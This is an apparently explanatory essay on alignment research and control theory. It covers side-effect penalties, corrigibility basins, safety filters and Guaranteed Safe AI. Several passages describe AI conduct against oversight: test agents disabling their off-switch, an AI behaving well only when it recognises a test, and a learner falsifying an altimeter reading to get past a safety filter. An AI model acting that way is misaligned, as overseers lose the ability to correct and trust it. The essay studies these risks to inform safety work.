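Suppose a room contains ten vases, each intact or broken, and nothing else can change. With all of them intact, the agent can reach all 1,024 combinations. Breaking one vase puts half of those combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking three raises it to 0.875, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999.

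Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure this way because they thought existing reachability criteria treated one broken vase the same as a hundred. A rule that asks only whether the agent can return to its earlier state gives the maximum penalty after the first break, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking the rest. In the room with ten vases, relative reachability only reduces the problem, since the tenth vase adds less than a thousandth to the penalty. The objection also applies less to the safety value than to a yes-or-no rule, because V distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred if the margin ℓ is minus the number of broken vases. But a designer who can write that margin already knows that vases matter, and Krakovna's group wanted a measure that didn't require that knowledge.

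The choice of baseline caused more trouble. In one of the small simulated worlds that Krakovna's group used, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as an irreversible loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have destroyed it. With "the agent never acted" as the baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if it had never acted. Both incentives disappeared when the baseline was instead the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Turner and colleagues had proposed this baseline, and Krakovna's group extended it to compare what would happen later in each case, so that the agent is also penalized for delayed damage.

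Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a car on a winding road because the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the car would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee inside, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but they find it hard to define without reference to a particular task. Reachability analysis computes this kind of fallback action, the one that keeps V from falling, but only after someone has specified the failure set.

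### Goals drawn at random

Turner and colleagues replace reachable states with reachable goals. The designer picks some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each of them. If Q_i(s, a) is the most it could collect under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ is doing nothing, then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λ·penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). Suppose two auxiliary goals have Q-values of 10 and 6 if the agent waits, and 7 and 6 if it breaks a machine. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.67, breaking the machine reduces the agent's reward by about 0.13. If each auxiliary reward is 1 in one particular state and 0 elsewhere, the measure closely resembles relative reachability, which Turner's group calls a special case of their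 measure.

Random goals can protect a goal that nobody wrote down because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. In the experiments, five random reward functions were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. If goals had little in common, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't cause side effects". The worlds were tiny grids, though, so the result is weak evidence of how much goals overlap in a factory or on the internet.

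The method, called attainable utility preservation, penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, to discourage it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that expects people to switch it off would gain the ability to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in tests with the "never acted" baseline, where agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch and agents penalised for any change left it alone.

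Even so, the simplest version of Turner's agent disabled the switch. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 per step while the agent is on, with the discount of 0.996 that Turner's agent used. Disabling the switch now has a value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it has a value of 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, or 0.4 per cent of the scale. The corrected version compares the two futures several steps ahead, when the agent is on in one and off in the other.

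Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation address a different problem from the safety value. Reachability analysis finds out whether a known failure is still avoidable, whereas these penalties are meant to limit damage when nobody knows what counts as failure. Both groups cite the neighbouring work and explain how theirs differs. Unlike reachability analysis, however, the penalties come with no safety guarantee. Turner and colleagues prove that learning converges, but not that the resulting agent is harmless, and the right penalty weight λ depends on the task. Above λ = 1 their agent never finishes, because reaching the goal ends the episode and its chance to pursue any auxiliary goal, and the penalty for that exceeds the reward of 1.

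*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restores a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores and adjusts λ during use by conformal calibration, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from observed errors. Like the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, this bound still allows an individual disaster.

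### A basin without a Lyapunov function

The idea that most resembles control theory comes from a blog post, *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017). The post calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes and stay in control of it. Most agents, Christiano argues, would want successors that share their own preferences, so any error in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent would instead want successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. Agents that start close enough to being corrigible should therefore become more so with each generation, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

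For a physical system, this would be a region of attraction, which Berkenkamp and colleagues certify with a function L that decreases at each step from every state where L ≤ c, except the target. For Christiano's claim, the state would be the AI's preferences, and a step would be the design of its successor. L would measure how far those preferences are from what the overseer wants, and c would be the largest distance that counts as close enough. Christiano gives a reason to expect L to fall, but he doesn't define L, the step or c, and describes his account as "not at all formal".

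His post discusses earlier writing on AI goals and cites no control theory, although a year earlier he had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which relates safe exploration to work in that field. He asks the question that Lyapunov's method answers, but he did not reinvent the method, since he uses the vocabulary of dynamical systems as a metaphor and proves nothing.

Trying to construct L can reveal problems that the metaphor hides. Suppose each new generation halves the errors that the overseer can see, while an error that nobody measures grows by a fifth. If the visible error starts at 0.5 and the hidden one at 0.01, then after ten generations the visible error is about 0.0005 and the hidden one 0.06. The system does better than ever on every available test, but after 26 generations the hidden error exceeds 1. This system has no Lyapunov function, because one growing error is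 enough to rule it out. Christiano concedes that some small changes to an agent would push it out of the basin, and says the task is to design agents whose likely successors avoid them.

Gillen attacks the claim on similar grounds, without the mathematics, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests soon stop revealing new leaks, and the builder then needs a theory of waves and corrosion. Similarly, training an AI against the bad behaviour that developers have noticed may teach it to pass the tests without removing the cause. Gillen agrees that better tools for inspecting models would help at the margin, but he expects their benefit to run out quickly. He concludes that this path is nearly certain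 to fail by imagining flaws that tests would miss, and he admits that this exercise could bias his estimate in either direction.

Others have done the mathematics for narrower cases. In *StROL* (2023), a robot estimates a person's preferences θ* from their corrections. The paper uses Lyapunov analysis to find the condition under which the estimate moves closer to θ*, and defines the basin of attraction as the set of human inputs that meet this condition. Adding a term learned in advance enlarges the basin, so that clumsier corrections still help. This makes the idea of a basin precise for one robot and one person, but does not cover an AI that designs its successor.

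*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) concerns shutdown. Its safe set contains the states in which people have complete control of the agent, for instance because it is off, and the agent cannot leave this set. Even if every nearly optimal policy in a model of the world is sure to reach the safe set in finite time, there can be worlds arbitrarily close to that model in which no nearly optimal policy ever reaches it. The paper also contains a positive theorem under stronger conditions. The negative result matters more for Christiano's argument, because his basin has to persist despite errors in everyone's model of the AI.

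Some researchers have abandoned the idea of a basin and tried to design corrigibility in directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) separates several safety objectives from the task reward, ranks them above it, and proves that the ranking survives approximation errors. It also assumes modest human vigilance. Max Harms, by contrast, wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal and expects a basin like Christiano's to form around it. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed.

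### No state to write down

A Lyapunov argument about an AI's preferences would need a list of numbers that describes them and a rule for how they change. In 2017 nobody had either for preferences, or for conversations, companies and most other places where people expected advanced AI to act. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge this problem in control, where hand-made representations and rigid models of human behaviour had limited the safety methods. They write that before their 2024 proposal, safety filters had existed only for physical systems with a few well-understood variables.

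They reply that the state can come from a language model's internal representation. The three language-model filters built since then show that a learned state can work, but not that it is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, which is where alignment researchers most need them. They also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a general AI.

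The lack of a state is a good explanation for the early years, because the counterargument depended on networks that did not yet exist. It is a weaker explanation now that chatbots provide a state on which researchers can test a safety value.

Scale explains surprisingly little of why alignment researchers rarely built on these methods, even though grid solvers stop at about six variables. Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between every pair of states, which means 100 million pairs in a world with 10,000 states, and they say that the exact method is not tractable beyond gridworlds. A grid solver for the safety value stores only one number per state. So researchers who passed over reachability analysis sometimes chose methods that scaled worse, hoping to approximate them later, as Fisac's group was doing with neural networks at about the same time. Scale does limit what anyone can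 prove about a large system today.

### An opponent inside the loop

Alignment researchers also worry that a capable AI may work against its safeguards. Gillen says that passing a corrigibility test isn't hard for an AI that knows it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that, in safety testing generally, a system could recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well when it sees them.

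A safety filter's proof assumes nothing about the learner's intentions, so it covers even a learner that is trying to crash the quadrotor. The guarantee no longer holds if the learner can act through a channel that the model leaves out. In the earlier example of a quadrotor that drops from 1.5 m, the filter has to step in after about 0.4 m. If the learner could make the altimeter read half a metre too high, the filter would step in about 13 cm later, and the quadrotor could hit the floor at almost 2 m/s. The theorems would still be true, but they would not apply to this quadrotor because they assume an accurate altimeter.

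Worst-case games are only a partial answer because, although they include an opponent, the designer must specify beforehand what the opponent can do. For two aircraft, engineering data gives the limits on thrust and angle of attack, but no comparable data exists for an AI that can write software or persuade its operators.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the problem and note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. As a remedy, they discuss extending the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors, memory and processors that provably reveal tampering and building larger systems from them. Bajcsy and Fisac require that unauthorised parties be unable to remove or alter the filter. Both requirements are sensible, and the quadrotor met them trivially.

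None of this shows that fear of a hostile AI turned anyone away from control theory. Krakovna's and Turner's groups don't give it as a reason, although both tested whether their agents would disable an off-switch. The possibility of a hostile AI is a strong reason to think the guarantees are limited, but it does little to explain who used them.

### Training, vocabulary and language models

Some evidence supports the social explanation. In an interview with Christiano, Filan (2021) introduces him as a researcher with a doctorate in learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, who went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team. That career did not require him to compute reachable sets. The vocabularies differ too. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "safety" for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour in general, not in the strict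 sense of formal methods. Bajcsy and Fisac call for a "rapprochement" between the two communities, which suggests they did not think the communities were already close.

But the researchers who passed over these methods often knew about them. Krakovna and colleagues thank Fisac for conversations, and Hadfield-Menell, Turner's co-author, was at Berkeley, where Tomlin's group worked. These researchers read the papers, met at least one of the authors and still chose a different tool. Separate venues cannot explain that choice, though they may explain why many others never considered these methods.

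The move to language models after 2020 probably prolonged the neglect, since it took alignment researchers away from systems with positions and speeds, but it came too late to be the original cause. Krakovna's paper dates from 2018 and Turner's from 2019, when both groups still used the small worlds in which a safety value is easy to compute. The effect of funding is harder to judge. Programmes for machines controlled by software helped pay for the control theorists' quadrotor flights, but this does not explain why alignment researchers chose other subjects.

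### The main exception

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for the kind of assurance that control theorists had long sought for vehicles. Its first author, David Dalrymple, listed his affiliation as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda, are among the other sixteen authors. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing will not be enough for dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its precautions within a day of release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that deeper engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

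They want every high-risk system to come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. All three have counterparts in research on learned control.

| Part | Quadrotor flights | Karnik and Bansal's language-model filter |
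|---|---|---|
| World model | Two equations and an interval for their error | The language model itself, run on training prompts |
| Safety specification | Stay between the floor and 2.8 m | A tweet classifier's score |
| Verifier | A Hamilton–Jacobi solution on a grid | Tests on prompts not used in training |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which means a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the state space it has covered after a finite time. Tests on a fixed set of prompts reach only level 2.

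The framework draws on control theory only in a general way. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that writing safety specifications is routine in controller design, and they mention guarantees that a drone will stay in a safe region. To handle people, they suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check every one, which is how reachability analysis treats a disturbance. In their example of a self-driving car, a monitor checks during the drive whether the world model's assumptions hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. Fisac's quadrotor had such a check in 2017. But neither Lyapunov functions nor Hamilton–Jacobi equations appear in the sections that define the framework. It draws more directly on formal verification, which means proving that programs are correct, and two of the co-authors, Sanjit Seshia and Alessandro Abate, have published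 on it.

One criticism is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes for an AI that acts once a second. To keep it at 99 per cent for a whole day, ε must be below about one in 8.6 million.

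They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. That doesn't quite follow, because an AI that wants to cause harm needs a model that is accurate for only one plan, while the verifier needs one that is accurate for everything the AI might do.

Their remaining argument is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This is their best argument, and it also applies to the quadrotor's disturbance bound, which an engineer could check in flight because somebody had written it down. But it does not show that a proof is worth the effort when its assumptions are unreliable.

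They hope that AI will do the work of writing proofs. A system trained only on mathematics and computer science, with a theorem prover as its whole environment, would have little opportunity to do harm, and a few hundred lines of code are enough to check its proofs. This would help with the verifier, but the specification would remain the harder part. They reply that AI could also propose specifications, criticise them and find cases in which two of them disagree, and that rival approaches need a formal target as well. But a wrong target does less damage when an approach offers weaker guarantees, whereas a proof that a chatbot satisfies a bad definition of harm might persuade people to trust it.

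### How well each explanation fits

The explanations differ on who should have used these tools, and the best supported is that alignment researchers lacked a failure set. If that was the obstacle, researchers who can state a failure should use methods from control or verification even for AI, and those who can't should avoid them even for toy problems. Both happened. Bajcsy and Fisac begin with critical needs and arrive at a safety filter, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with pathogens and logins. Krakovna's and Turner's groups did without the safety value even in worlds of a few dozen squares, and they gave the lack of a failure set as their reason.

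The next explanation is the lack of a usable state and dynamics. It fits the timing, since safety filters for conversations appeared only after large language models had supplied a representation to work with. Control theorists also cite this lack as a limitation. But it cannot explain why work on the gridworlds rarely used these methods, since the state there was a short list of positions.

Social distance would predict that people with ties to control used its tools and that others did not. The second prediction holds fairly well, since control theorists built the filters for language models and researchers in formal verification helped write the main exception. The first fails for Krakovna and Hadfield-Menell, who had ties to control but did not use its tools. Christiano's post is an ambiguous case, because it does not draw on control theory even though he had co-written an agenda that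 cited it. Distance therefore probably reduced the number of people who considered these methods, but it did not determine what the best-informed people did.

Scale ranks below these reasons because the methods that alignment researchers chose instead also took substantial resources. The possibility that an AI might attack its own safeguards ranks last because nobody in these cases gave it as a reason for choosing other methods. It would rank much higher as a reason for caution, since it is the only one of the five that becomes harder to address as AI systems become more capable.
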